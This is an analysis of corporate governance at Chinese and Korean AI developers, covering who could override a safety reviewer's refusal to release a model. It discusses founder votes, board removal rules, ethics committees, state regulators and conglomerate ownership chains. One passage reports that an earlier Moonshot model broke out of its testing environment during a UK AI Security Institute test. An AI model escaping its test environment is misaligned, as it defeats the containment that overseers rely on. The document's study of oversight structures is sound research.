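Yan needs the support of about a third of all the other shares to remove the director, because removal is a reserved matter and his weighted votes don't count (second column). If they did, he could remove the director even if every other shareholder objected.

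Fewer votes are enough if some shareholders stay away. Let *f* be the founder's fraction of all the shares and *t* the fraction of the other shares that vote. The founder wins if the fraction *s* of those votes that supports the removal is more than

s = ½ × (1 − f / (t(1 − f))).

With *f* at 25.22%, Yan needs 33.1% of the other votes if all of them are cast, 28.9% if four-fifths are, and 21.9% if three-fifths are. He needs none if only a third are cast. WireScreen put his equity at 22.7% after a placement of new shares in July, which raises the 33.1% to about 35%. The percentage he needs may rise again, because in August MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) also asked shareholders to refresh the directors' mandate to issue shares.

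Alibaba is also a large shareholder, with 12.6% of the shares in April, and its subsidiaries together are one of MiniMax's five largest suppliers. If Alibaba sided with Yan, the two would have 37.9% and could win any vote in which less than about 76% of the shares took part. An independent director's protection at MiniMax therefore depends on how many investors vote and how Alibaba votes.

Yan could probably override a refusal to release a model without removing an independent director. MiniMax's board has nine members: four executives including Yan, two non-executive directors and three independent directors. Suppose the five who do not work for him vote to uphold the refusal and the four executives vote to release. Yan could request a shareholders' meeting, as any holder of 10% of the shares may, and remove the two non-executive directors. They are not independent directors under the listing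 rules, so their removal is not a reserved matter and his 71.49% of the votes would decide it. The remaining seven directors would then approve the release by four votes to three.

He would lose some time, though. MiniMax's directors have 21 days to respond to a shareholder's request for a meeting and may schedule it up to 21 days after that. If they do nothing, the shareholder may call the meeting. A board that used all its time could delay the release for about six weeks, which is how long the engineers in the chemical-weapons example needed to fix the safeguards. This delay is more useful to a safety reviewer at MiniMax than the protection the independent directors offer, which the founder can bypass.

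### Committees without a stated remit over model safety

This all assumes that the refusal reaches the board. MiniMax reserves major matters of strategy, budget and risk management for the board and leaves daily operations to management, but it does not list the release of a model in either category. Yan is both chairman and chief executive, which the board defends on the grounds that it gives the company consistent leadership and prompt decisions. He was still chairman in August 2026, and the same three executives served with him, according to MiniMax's *Date of Board Meeting* (2026). If he treats a release as daily business, the reviewer has to find a director willing to raise it with the board.

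The board has four committees. The audit, remuneration and nomination committees are standard for a Hong Kong company, and the corporate governance committee exists because of the weighted voting rights. The annual report does not mention model safety or release decisions among their duties.

MiniMax's audit committee comes closest to being a safety reviewer. It oversees risk management and internal control, and is specifically responsible for environmental, social and governance risks. MiniMax lists product responsibility among its 24 material issues in that area, so a director could argue that an unsafe model falls within the committee's remit. But the committee can only make recommendations to the board, and Yan could use his weighted votes to remove one of its three members, the non-executive director Liu Wei.

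The corporate governance committee consists of the three independent directors and reviews conflicts of interest between the founders and the company or its other shareholders. A safety dispute would not obviously count as one. *Relationship with Our Controlling Shareholders*, a chapter of MiniMax's draft listing document, describes these conflicts mainly as transactions in which Yan has a material interest. He cannot vote his shares on those. But when a founder releases a model over a safety objection, the other shareholders may well also want the product on sale before the competitor's.

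Yan sits on the remuneration committee, which recommends pay for senior managers, and his co-founder Yun Yeyi sits on the nomination committee, which suggests candidates for the board. Independent directors chair both committees, but the board has only three, and one of them, Huang Guobin, sits on all four committees. The audit committee met once in the first months after the listing.

A company can give any of these committees a role in safety, or set up another committee for it. Chinese government rules, which are separate from the listing rules, also require an ethics committee for some research.

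### What the four companies publish about release decisions

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu do not seem to have published who decides whether to release a model, or what happens if a safety reviewer objects. The most specific public promise from Zhipu and DeepSeek is an industry pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They were among the first seventeen companies to sign it, in December 2024, though the English translation calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest". Another was Shanghai Xiyu Technology, which appears to be MiniMax's operating company. Moonshot was not among the seventeen, though it may have signed since.

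The signatories promised to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, define risk baselines, and have experts test models before each release or update. These promises begin to meet the third condition for a refusal to hold, that the reviewer has information, staff and a budget. The text does not address the other conditions, apart from a general acceptance of oversight by all stakeholders, so a company could keep every promise while its chief executive overrode every refusal.

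Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments, international promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. As of January 2025, it was the only Chinese company to have done so. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Seoul text with the Chinese one. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and on open-source models, while the Seoul text centres on red lines that a model should not cross and what a company will do if it does. The Seoul text is closer to a rule for refusing, but it doesn't specify who inside Zhipu decides that a model has crossed a line.

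Singer thinks the Chinese pledge carries more weight than a voluntary text usually would, because the industry ministry guides the alliance, and the alliance's earlier recommendations contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That may make a company take its promises seriously, but it does not give a safety leader any power over the chief executive.

MiniMax has published more because listed companies are required to. Before it releases a product or an update, it reviews the legal risks and obtains any approvals it needs from the authorities. It describes three lines of risk management, in order: business teams, the legal team and internal audit. The chapters on governance and risk management do not name anyone who can stop a release on safety grounds.

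MiniMax's whistleblowing policy is more useful than its committees. Employees can report misconduct anonymously, go directly to the chair of the audit committee if there is a conflict of interest, and report to outside regulators without breaching confidentiality agreements. The company forbids dismissing or demoting anyone for reporting in good faith. But the policy covers improper, illegal and fraudulent behaviour, and a chief executive who hears a safety objection and releases the model anyway may have done nothing of that kind.

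| Company | Final decision or appeal | Protection from dismissal | Information, staff and budget | Route outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Nothing known | Nothing known | Promised safety teams and tests before release; no budget stated | General promise of openness |
| Moonshot | Nothing known | Nothing known | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| Zhipu | Promised red lines; no named decision-maker | Nothing known | Same promise as DeepSeek | General promise of openness |
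| MiniMax | Legal review before release; no committee with a stated power to stop one | Ban on retaliation for reports of misconduct | Same promise as DeepSeek; directors can take outside advice at the company's expense | Staff may report misconduct to regulators |

A company with a blank in the table may still have a working internal process. Companies have commercial reasons not to publish how they decide on releases, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed, so stock exchange rules don't require them to report on their governance. But a reviewer can't appeal publicly to a rule that nobody outside the company has seen, and a chief executive can more easily ignore an unpublished rule.

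### Whether independent directors use their votes

Even an independent director with a remit and a secure seat may not vote against management. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines the votes of individual independent directors at Chinese public companies from 2004 to 2012. Dissent was uncommon. Directors with the most at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent, and those who did later gained more board seats and were less likely to be punished by regulators.

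Ma and Khanna (2016) also studied Chinese listed companies, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, and found a less encouraging pattern. Independent directors tended to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left the board, or in the last 60 days before their own departure or the chair's. Dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships. The two studies disagree about how dissent affects a director's career, but the finding on timing matters most here because the chair of a company like MiniMax is its founder, and nothing suggests that he is about to leave.

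Recorded votes probably understate the influence of independent directors, since a founder who hears a private objection may withdraw or change a proposal before anyone votes. They can also overstate it if a director objects only when it no longer matters. Neither study is about safety decisions, and both cover years before any of these four companies existed. Chinese law gives directors of joint-stock companies one reason to record an objection. If a board resolution breaks the law or the articles and causes the company serious loss, the directors who took part are liable, but a director whose objection is in the minutes may escape liability. This rule helps with illegal releases but does little about a release that is legal but unsafe.

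### Letting minority shareholders choose some directors

The obvious explanation for the pattern that Ma and Khanna found is that directors are reluctant to oppose the person who appointed them and can end their term. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue that independent directors cannot be expected to check a controlling shareholder who decides whether they are elected and whether they stay. They propose making some independent directors accountable to the other investors, who would decide, or at least strongly influence, their election or retention.

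Hong Kong's reserved matters partly limit a controlling founder's power over independent directors. At MiniMax, Yan's shares lose their extra votes in the election of an independent director, but he can still vote them. On the April figures, he needs the support of about 77.7 million of the other 234.5 million shares to remove one. If he could not vote his own shares, he would need about 117.3 million.

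Chinese law offers a different tool, cumulative voting, which a joint-stock company may adopt. Each share gets as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its holder can give them all to one candidate. To be certain of one seat out of *n*, a group needs more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes cast, which is 12.5% when there are seven seats. If Moonshot's Beijing company were a joint-stock company with seven seats, the shareholders other than Yang could fill three of them by voting together. At DeepSeek, the national fund's 0.39% would not guarantee it a seat on a board of fewer than 256. Cumulative voting applies only to elections, so a founder with a majority could still remove the minority's director by an ordinary resolution. Retention, which the proposal also addresses, therefore matters as much as election.

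Bebchuk and Hamdani would give directors who answer to other investors a special role only in decisions where the controller's interests clearly diverge from those investors' interests, such as a deal between the company and the founder's other businesses. The founder would still control strategy. This limit is their reply to the usual objection that such directors would obstruct a founder whom the investors chose to back, and might divide the board or leak its confidential business.

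That answer creates a difficulty for safety, because the decision to release a model is mostly strategy. A safety version of the proposal would have to widen the directors' role to cover releases, which would expose it to the objection that the narrow version was designed to avoid. It would also rely on investors to care about safety. They may care if an accident would destroy the value of their shares, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the company, and investors gain from an early launch just as the founder does. Directors chosen by minority shareholders would be harder for a founder to dismiss and more likely to give a safety reviewer a fair hearing, but they would have no particular reason to agree with the reviewer.

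## The Chinese state as an authority over founders

A founder with most of the votes can outvote any other shareholder but cannot overrule a government order to stop. Chinese authorities regulate an AI company's services, require it to have an ethics committee, own some of its shares, and may work through a Communist Party organisation inside it. A safety reviewer needs to know whether the authorities could stop a release through each of these channels, and whether an internal refusal to approve the release would prompt them to act.

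### Registering and inspecting AI services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has the most direct power. Stan (2026) explains in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that it licenses AI services for the domestic market, polices data transfers abroad and can order a company to withdraw a product. It can act without a court, and even a founder with the power to replace every director would have to comply with its orders.

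The duty to register depends largely on a service's effect on public opinion. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway opinion or mobilise people have had to file those algorithms and carry out a security assessment. Since January 2023, the filing duty has also covered companies whose tools generate text, speech, images or video, including those that supply the technology to others. Han Kun's summary of what regulators look for under these rules includes unfair pricing, protection for minors and the authenticity of generated content, but does not mention help with weapons.

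Both sets of rules apply to services offered in China, so a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally might never have to file. A company that does file describes its own model, and none of the duties Han Kun lists would require it to disclose that its head of safety had objected.

### Ethics committees required by law

Ethics committees come closer to meeting the four conditions for a safety reviewer. Two sets of trial measures govern them. The first, from 2023, covers all fields of science. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Ten government departments issued the second, specific to AI, on 3 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation.

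| | 2023 measures, all sciences | 2026 measures, AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations in AI, life sciences or medicine whose research touches ethically sensitive areas | Companies and institutions doing AI research or development, in line with the 2023 rule |
| Who sits on it | At least seven people, including technical peers, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and members from other organisations | Also specialists in AI and its applications |
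| How it decides | Two-thirds of the members present, with at least five attending | At least five attending, normally within 30 days |
| What it may stop | It can reject a project, and suspend or end one it has approved | The same |
| Resources | The company must provide staff, offices and funding and ensure independence | The same |

A company without a suitable committee must send its projects to an outside service centre, which local authorities or ministries set up and supervise.

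On paper, a committee's refusal is stronger than anything the four companies have published about their own procedures. The project's leader can appeal only to the committee itself, within three working days, and the 2026 measures give the chief executive no power to overrule it. A minority can also block approval, because two-thirds of the members attending must agree. If seven attend, five must agree, so three can block a project. But a formal rejection also needs two-thirds, so a divided committee may reach no decision.

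Committee members have little protection. The 2026 measures contain no article against dismissing or punishing a member for a refusal. The 2023 rules on membership limit terms to five years but set no minimum. They also do not specify who appoints and removes members, so a chief executive may be able to replace them. The committee writes its own charter, which could restrict removals, and members from other organisations do not depend on the founder for their main job. However, a single outside member may be enough to satisfy the rule. Members must also keep the company's technical secrets, which makes public protest risky.

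An outside service centre is safer in this respect because the founder cannot dismiss its staff. But the company chooses which centre to commission, and the 2026 measures do not stop it from choosing another next time.

### What state experts add to a committee's decision

Some projects need a second review by experts whom the government selects. The 2026 measures list three kinds:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
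- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

A general-purpose chatbot could plausibly fall into the second group. After the company's committee approves such a project, the company must apply to the local authority, which convenes at least five experts, none of them from the committee. The experts judge whether the approval was lawful and reasonable and reply within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion, as a question-and-answer article in the newspaper 中国电子报 also explains.

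This second review helps if a founder has filled the committee with loyal members, because their approval is not enough. It doesn't help a committee that refuses approval, because only approvals go to the experts.

In the chemical-weapons example from the first section, the company learns on 20 May that its model gives testers working help far more often than its framework allows. If the measures cover the project, its leader must report the change in risk, and the ethics committee can suspend the work whatever the board thinks. The founder, with 60% of the votes, has the committee replaced, and the new members approve the model the next day. But if the model is on the government's list, a significant change in risk also requires a new expert review, which could take until about 20 June, 19 days after the planned release. The board's resistance gained 11 days. The experts might also reject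 the approval, and the new committee could not easily ignore that rejection.

Two provisions weaken this safeguard. A project may skip the expert review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic content, and those rules make ethical compliance a condition. This could exempt many chatbots. Under the 2023 measures, the experts must also consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science when they judge whether an approval was reasonable.

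The 2026 measures set no fines of their own and leave violations to be handled under China's laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Companies and authorities must open channels for reporting violations. A committee member whose company ignored the committee's rejection could use one, but the measures do not guarantee protection for people who report.

The ethics review system is also new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) described a programme, announced in May, to help companies set up ethics committees and to experiment with service centres. In August, the industry ministry was still organising trials in several cities, according to 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). So little has been published about releases at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu that an outsider cannot tell whether an ethics committee has ever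 refused one of their models.

### What the state can do with its shares

The National AI Industry Investment Fund is the only outside investor with a vote at DeepSeek, but its 0.39% stake is too small for the fund alone to elect a director, block a change to the articles of association or call a shareholders' meeting. The stake would have to be about 26 times larger to call a meeting and about 85 times larger to block an amendment.

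As a registered shareholder, the fund can still make Liang Wenfeng call a meeting, inspect board resolutions and sue on the company's behalf. It could use these powers against a release only if it knew about the dispute and cared about it.

State-linked investors played a much larger part in DeepSeek's second round than in the first, according to 郑, who lists China Mobile, China Telecom and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities among the participants. Their shares carry no votes and give them no influence over the board. They may still have informal influence, since a telecoms operator can be an important customer or partner.

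The state's economic interest in Moonshot is much larger but harder to find. WireScreen traced the shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company to their ultimate owners and found that eighteen government bodies held a combined indirect interest of 18.1% as of 6 August 2026. None was among the company's thirteen direct shareholders. The largest interests belonged to the national pension reserve fund (7.4%), Shenzhen's finance bureau (2.7%) and the central government's agency for state-owned companies (1.3%). Thirteen of the eighteen held between 0.1% and 0.6% each.

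These eighteen bodies invested in funds that invested in Moonshot, sometimes through further partnerships, so the managers of those funds normally cast the votes. A pension fund and a district office also have no obvious reason to coordinate. Even if all eighteen held their shares directly and voted together, they could call a meeting but not outvote Yang Zhilin's 51.8%. To block an amendment to the articles, they would need about 15 percentage points more from other investors.

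State shareholders might matter more at Zhipu, where no one has a majority. WireScreen reports that government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua University 3.5% when Zhipu listed. Eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2%. In a close vote against them, the state stakes could help protect a board that had upheld a refusal. But Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua, so the university could just as easily side with the founders.

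### Party organisations inside companies

Chinese company law provides for Communist Party organisations in companies and requires companies to support their activities. In companies that the state owns or controls, the Party organisation has a leading role and discusses major business decisions. The law gives it no comparable role in private companies, and state stakes of 0.39% in DeepSeek and 18.1% in Moonshot do not amount to control.

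A Party organisation could still influence a founder informally. Its members can report to higher Party bodies, and a founder who needs licences and state customers has good reason to listen. Evidence about DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu is very thin, however, and no public account seems to describe a Party organisation intervening in a decision about a model at any of them. WireScreen counted seven Party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI in a February 2025 list, most of them officials or laboratory directors and one a chief executive. That count is weak evidence about Party organisations, because ordinary employees can form one without the founder being a member.

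### Moonshot's move onshore

The state's power is easier to observe when a company needs its permission. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had to unwind its offshore holding structure to gain regulatory approval (*Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times). Two unnamed sources said it had to become a China-based company before applying to list. WireScreen describes similar regulatory pressure across the industry. StepFun, another developer, dismantled its offshore structure in April, and MiniMax is the only one of the five leading start-ups that still has a holding company abroad.

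If the sources are right, regulators changed Moonshot's legal form without owning any of its registered shares, even though its founder, Yang, apparently had a majority. Yang could have refused, but then Moonshot could not have listed. The 51.8% figure from August may be out of date, because foreign investors in the offshore company would need to move or sell their stakes.

The restructuring puts Moonshot's parent company under Chinese law, which makes it easier for Chinese authorities to supervise but gives safety reviewers no new power. Regulators seem to have used their leverage to change where the company is registered, and nothing in the reports links the demand to the safety of Moonshot's models. They could also make a working ethics committee a condition of listing, but they would lose much of their leverage once the shares were trading.

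### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused seven Chinese AI companies of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting its answers. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had begun an investigation.

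The regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. It sent officials to their offices to interview senior executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. Officials feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States, possibly in breach of data-security law.

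Stan reports that Alibaba was not the focus of the investigation, even though Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it, compared with about 23 million to Moonshot and just over 12 million to DeepSeek. Investigators apparently gave more weight to the examples in Anthropic's report than to these totals, because the examples suggested that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent live customer conversations abroad. The investigation concerned where data went and, as far as the reports show, did not examine what any model could do.

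When the news broke, the regulator had not yet decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator does not seem to have announced an outcome by late November. According to a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, it was unclear how the investigation might affect Moonshot's planned listing in early 2027, but the company was still preparing to list.

Another part of the government soon defended DeepSeek. In October, the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the order and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. Disciplining a company at home is compatible with protecting it abroad, but the two responses suggest that officials see DeepSeek as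 a national asset as well as a risk.

The investigation shows that officials can question a founder's senior staff within days, regardless of who holds the votes. But they acted on a foreign competitor's public accusation, not a warning from inside either company. A reviewer would have a strong case to bring to this regulator if a product was leaking data, but might not know which agency to call if a model helped with chemical weapons.

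### Where the state's aims and a safety reviewer's aims overlap

The best evidence that the state can supply the missing check on founders comes from cyber security. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive skills. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship, which users need to run and modify the model themselves. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading".

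Moonshot's case matters most here because no shareholder could have stopped Yang from releasing the stronger version of his model. If he held back because of the government, he did so over a severe risk and before the ban took effect. The timing alone does not prove that the government influenced him, since companies had other reasons to be careful. In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, for example, an earlier Moonshot model broke out of its testing environment. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the proposal. Ding and Anderson do not name DeepSeek among the companies that reduced their models' abilities, although the security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used its model against organisations in 14 countries.

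Cyberattacks are also the severe risk on which a government and a safety reviewer are most likely to agree, because the same tools can be used against the country that made them. Their concerns overlap less on other risks. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* says in its introduction to the draft of the 2026 ethics rules that the committees were to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The final rules cover discrimination, privacy, explainability and users' control over a system. They also require tests of benefit against risk and of behaviour in extreme situations, which are broad enough to cover help with weapons, but a committee would have to interpret them that way.

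Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China's AI safety framework lists severe risks such as nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Its main criticism is that China has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, and that the agencies with authority lack the specialist skills to test them. A regulator that received the failed chemical-weapons result might have to rely on the company to interpret it, and would then have to weigh the founder's explanation against the reviewer's. Asia Society finds a similar gap in the United States.

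AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is more sceptical. It judged that frontier safety came second to development and economic growth, and that China's new AI safety association had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mainly on international engagement. The export proposal and the ethics rules came later and weaken that judgment, but they do not overturn it. Global Times' *China’s trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, a state newspaper editorial, cites a five-year plan that aims to speed up innovation and regulation together. Investors doubted that this could be done without harming AI companies. *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, said that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by as much as 7.4% and 6.3% after news of the data investigation. It quoted a fund manager who said that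 unclear regulation might slow the development of Chinese models.

When a reviewer refuses to approve an important model, a government that wants both safety and speed has to choose between them. Officials might support the reviewer, even against a founder who held every vote, if they feared an attack on Chinese networks. But they might side with the founder if they feared falling behind American developers, and the reviewer would then have no higher authority in China to appeal to.

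## How group heads control AI units in Korean conglomerates

In a Korean conglomerate, the person who makes the final decision may hold no post in the company that trains the model, own very little of it, and work for a different company. A safety reviewer may therefore find it harder to know whom to persuade than a reviewer under the Chinese founders, who run the companies they control.

South Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, designates every business group with assets of at least 5 trillion won and names a head for each. The April 2026 list covered 102 groups with 3,538 companies (양, *쿠팡 총수 ‘법인→김범석’ 바뀐다*, 2026). The Commission considers conduct as well as shareholdings. When the head of the construction group Jungheung died, it chose his eldest son partly because he held the highest post and had a dominant influence over the affiliates. The online retailer Coupang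 had been allowed to count as its own group head on condition that the founder's relatives took no part in management. The Commission ended that exemption and named the founder, Kim Bom-suk, after finding that his brother had chaired hundreds of meetings on logistics and delivery and had called in the heads of major affiliates to review weekly results.

### A chain of 30% holdings

Suppose a family owns 30% of company A, A owns 30% of company B, and B owns 30% of company C, which trains AI models. The family's indirect stake in C is only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if no other shareholder in any of the three companies holds close to 30%, the family controls the largest block of votes in each. It chooses A's directors, who decide how A votes at B, whose directors decide how B votes at C. As with Zhipu's eight shareholders, a block of about 30% can win an election alone if turnout stays below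 about 60%.

At C, the family has 30% of the votes but 2.7% of the economic interest, an ownership-control gap of 27.3 percentage points. Each additional 30% holding in the chain cuts the economic interest by 70% without changing the votes, so the family's interest in a fourth company would be 0.81%.

If C is worth 10 trillion won, B's 30% stake is worth 3 trillion. If A and B have no other assets and no debts, A's stake in B is worth 900 billion and the family's stake in A is worth 270 billion. Buying 30% of C directly would cost the family 3 trillion.

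The family also bears only a small share of losses at C. If an unsafe release destroyed 1 trillion won of C's value, the family would lose 27 billion won and other investors the rest. The family would also get only 2.7% of the profit from a successful launch, so its small stake does not by itself make it reckless. But if the family owns 50% of another affiliate that sells products built on C's model, it has a strong reason to want an early launch and only a weak one to worry about losses at C.

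A family can lose control at any company in the chain. An investor who gathered 31% of A could outvote the family and would gain control of B and C as well. Families therefore have most reason to protect their stake at the top, and Korean group heads have done so. 브레이크뉴스's *대기업 총수, 개인지분 축소에도 지배력↑* (2026) describes a study by the research firm Leaders Index of 31 groups over the ten years to 2025. The heads' average stake across their groups fell from 6.1% to 3.9%, but they increased their holdings in the core company at the top. The affiliates' stakes in one another rose from 49.4% to 56.8%.

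### What the Fair Trade Commission's figures measure

The Commission's latest ownership figures, published on 3 September 2026, cover the 3,293 companies in the 89 groups headed by a person rather than a company. Families held an average of 3.5% of the shares and affiliates held 55.5%. Total in-group holdings were 61.4%, including shares held by executives and non-profit foundations and treasury shares (shares that a company has bought back from investors), as 김 reported in *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%* (2026).

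세계일보's *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%로 61.4% 내부 지배* (2026) puts the share held by group heads' families at 3.5% and in-group holdings at 61.4%, a gap of 57.9 percentage points. A year earlier, in-group holdings averaged 62.4% across 81 groups. The family share has moved between about 3.5% and 3.7%. An official told 김 that the Commission views the gap negatively and wants groups to sell affiliate shares or clarify the links of control.

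That number differs from the ownership-control gap defined above because the Commission counts only the shares a family holds directly in the group's companies, not what the family owns through them. For example, a parent with 10 billion won of share capital might wholly own a subsidiary with 90 billion. A family that directly holds half of the parent has 5 billion won of the group's 100 billion, or 5%, but its look-through interest in both companies is 50%. The Commission's figures are good evidence that affiliates' shareholdings provide most of the votes in Korean groups, but they don't measure how much a family stands to lose at one AI developer.

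Some groups arrange their holdings in a circle, so that A owns part of B, B part of C, and C part of A. Each company's votes then help the family control the next, without new money from the family. These loops fell from 1,435 to 233 in a year, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *대기업 순환출자 고리·자기주식 비중 감소* (2026), though nearly all of the drop came from the food group Sajo. Hyundai Motor still had four. LG and SK have a holding company at the top instead, which makes their ownership chains easier to follow.

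### LG's research institute

LG AI Research develops the EXAONE models. It has no shareholders or directors of its own because it is a unit of the LG Management Development Institute, a company that also runs a business research centre and a training academy. LG set up the unit there in 2020, with 16 affiliates taking part.

LG's holding company, LG Corp., owns 100% of the institute, according to LG's *2026년 2분기경영실적* (2026). The Koo family and the people and bodies connected with it held 43.4% of LG Corp.'s ordinary shares at the end of June 2026. That is enough to elect its directors without other shareholders' support unless turnout exceeds 86.8% of the shares. LG's *Board of Directors* lists the group head, Koo Kwang-mo, as both chairman and chief executive of LG Corp. He personally held only about 16% at the end of 2024, so he depends on relatives voting with him.

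LG's other businesses, lower down the group, resemble the model chain. Of the ten stakes that LG's chart shows in its electronics, chemicals and telecoms affiliates, eight lie between 33% and 41%. LG AI Research, by contrast, has no outside investors between it and the holding company. Reforms to the Commercial Act that began to take effect in July 2026 apply to listed companies. The Justice Ministry presents them as a way to bring more shareholders' views into company decisions, but they give nobody a vote at LG AI Research, which is unlisted and has a single shareholder.

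The institute also earns too little to fund frontier models itself. Its operating profit fell to 4.0 billion won in the first half of 2026, from 8.5 billion a year earlier, as AI infrastructure costs rose. In July it released K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Asia Economy's *Hongrak Lee and Woohyung Lim, Co-Chief Researchers at LG AI Research Institute* credits the EXAONE models to the holding company's steady support and investment. A safety team at the institute has a budget only as long as the group keeps funding it.

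### SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics

SK Telecom, a listed mobile operator, trains its A.X models in-house. The group head, Chey Tae-won, held about 18% of the holding company, SK Inc., at the end of 2024, and SK Inc. held about 30% of SK Telecom. He therefore has an indirect economic interest of roughly 5.4% in SK Telecom but about 30% of its votes.

SK Inc.'s treasury shares make Chey's position somewhat stronger. They amounted to 24.6% of its shares in the Commission's 2026 figures, the highest proportion at any listed affiliate in which a controlling family owns shares. Treasury shares carry no votes and receive no dividends, so 18% of all SK Inc. shares is nearly 24% of the shares that do. If Chey's stake has not changed since 2024, his look-through interest in SK Telecom is about 7%. The Commission's figure for his family's direct holdings across the whole SK group is 0.40%, which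 shows that the group-wide measure is a poor guide to the family's interest in one company.

Samsung Research, the AI research organisation that developed Samsung's Gauss models, is part of Samsung Electronics, not a separate legal entity. Samsung's *Shareholder Structure* lists the major shareholder and related parties as holding 20% of the company's ordinary shares at the end of March 2026. Affiliates hold most of that stake. At the end of 2024, the group head, Lee Jae-yong, personally held about 1.6%, while Samsung Life Insurance held about 8.5% and Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company, held about 5%. Lee held about 19% of Samsung C&T and 10% of Samsung Life, and Samsung C&T held about 19% of Samsung Life.

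His look-through interest in Samsung Electronics is the sum of these routes:

1.6% + (0.19 × 5%) + (0.10 × 8.5%) + (0.19 × 0.19 × 8.5%) ≈ 3.7%.

The longest route, through both Samsung C&T and the insurer, adds only 0.3 percentage points of economic interest but connects him to the largest block of votes. The group can use somewhat fewer votes than the 20% suggests, because Korean competition law restricts how a conglomerate's insurers may vote their shares in affiliates.

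These blocks give their holders very different power over a board that resists. Under the Commercial Act, electing a director takes more than half of the votes cast, representing at least a quarter of all shares. Removing one before the end of a term takes two-thirds of the votes cast, representing at least a third of all shares. SK Inc. has enough shares to elect a director but not to remove one, and the Samsung bloc does not have enough to do either.

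| Company | Block above it | Turnout below which the block elects directors alone | Can the block remove a director alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG Management Development Institute | LG Corp., 100% (August 2026) | Any | Yes |
| LG Corp. | Related parties, 43.4% (June 2026) | 86.8% | Only if turnout is below about 65% |
| SK Telecom | SK Inc., about 30% (end of 2024) | About 60% | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Related parties, 20% (March 2026) | None, because 20% is less than a quarter of all the shares | No |

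If a chief executive at SK Telecom or Samsung Electronics sided with a safety reviewer, the group head would find it hard to force them out mid-term through a shareholders' vote. The group head's power at these companies rests on other things.

### Appointments, business reviews and group offices

Each autumn, LG reviews its affiliates and then announces their executive appointments. 박 reported in *구광모, LG 전 계열사 사업보고회 돌입* (2026) that Koo would chair about a month of business reviews from 19 October. The chief executives and division heads of every affiliate would attend, and AI would be high on the agenda. In September, Koo had asked the group's presidents to act quickly and persistently so that LG could win in AI.

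On 19 November, LG announced promotions for 132 people across the group, including the head of the laboratory that builds EXAONE. Each affiliate's board approved its own appointments, according to 박's *LG그룹, AI·기술인재 전진배치* (2026), but the group presented them as a single round that reflected Koo's emphasis on technical talent. Most chief executives kept their jobs. A chief executive who had upheld an unwelcome safety refusal in August would have explained the year's results to Koo in October or November and learned soon afterwards whether they would keep their job.

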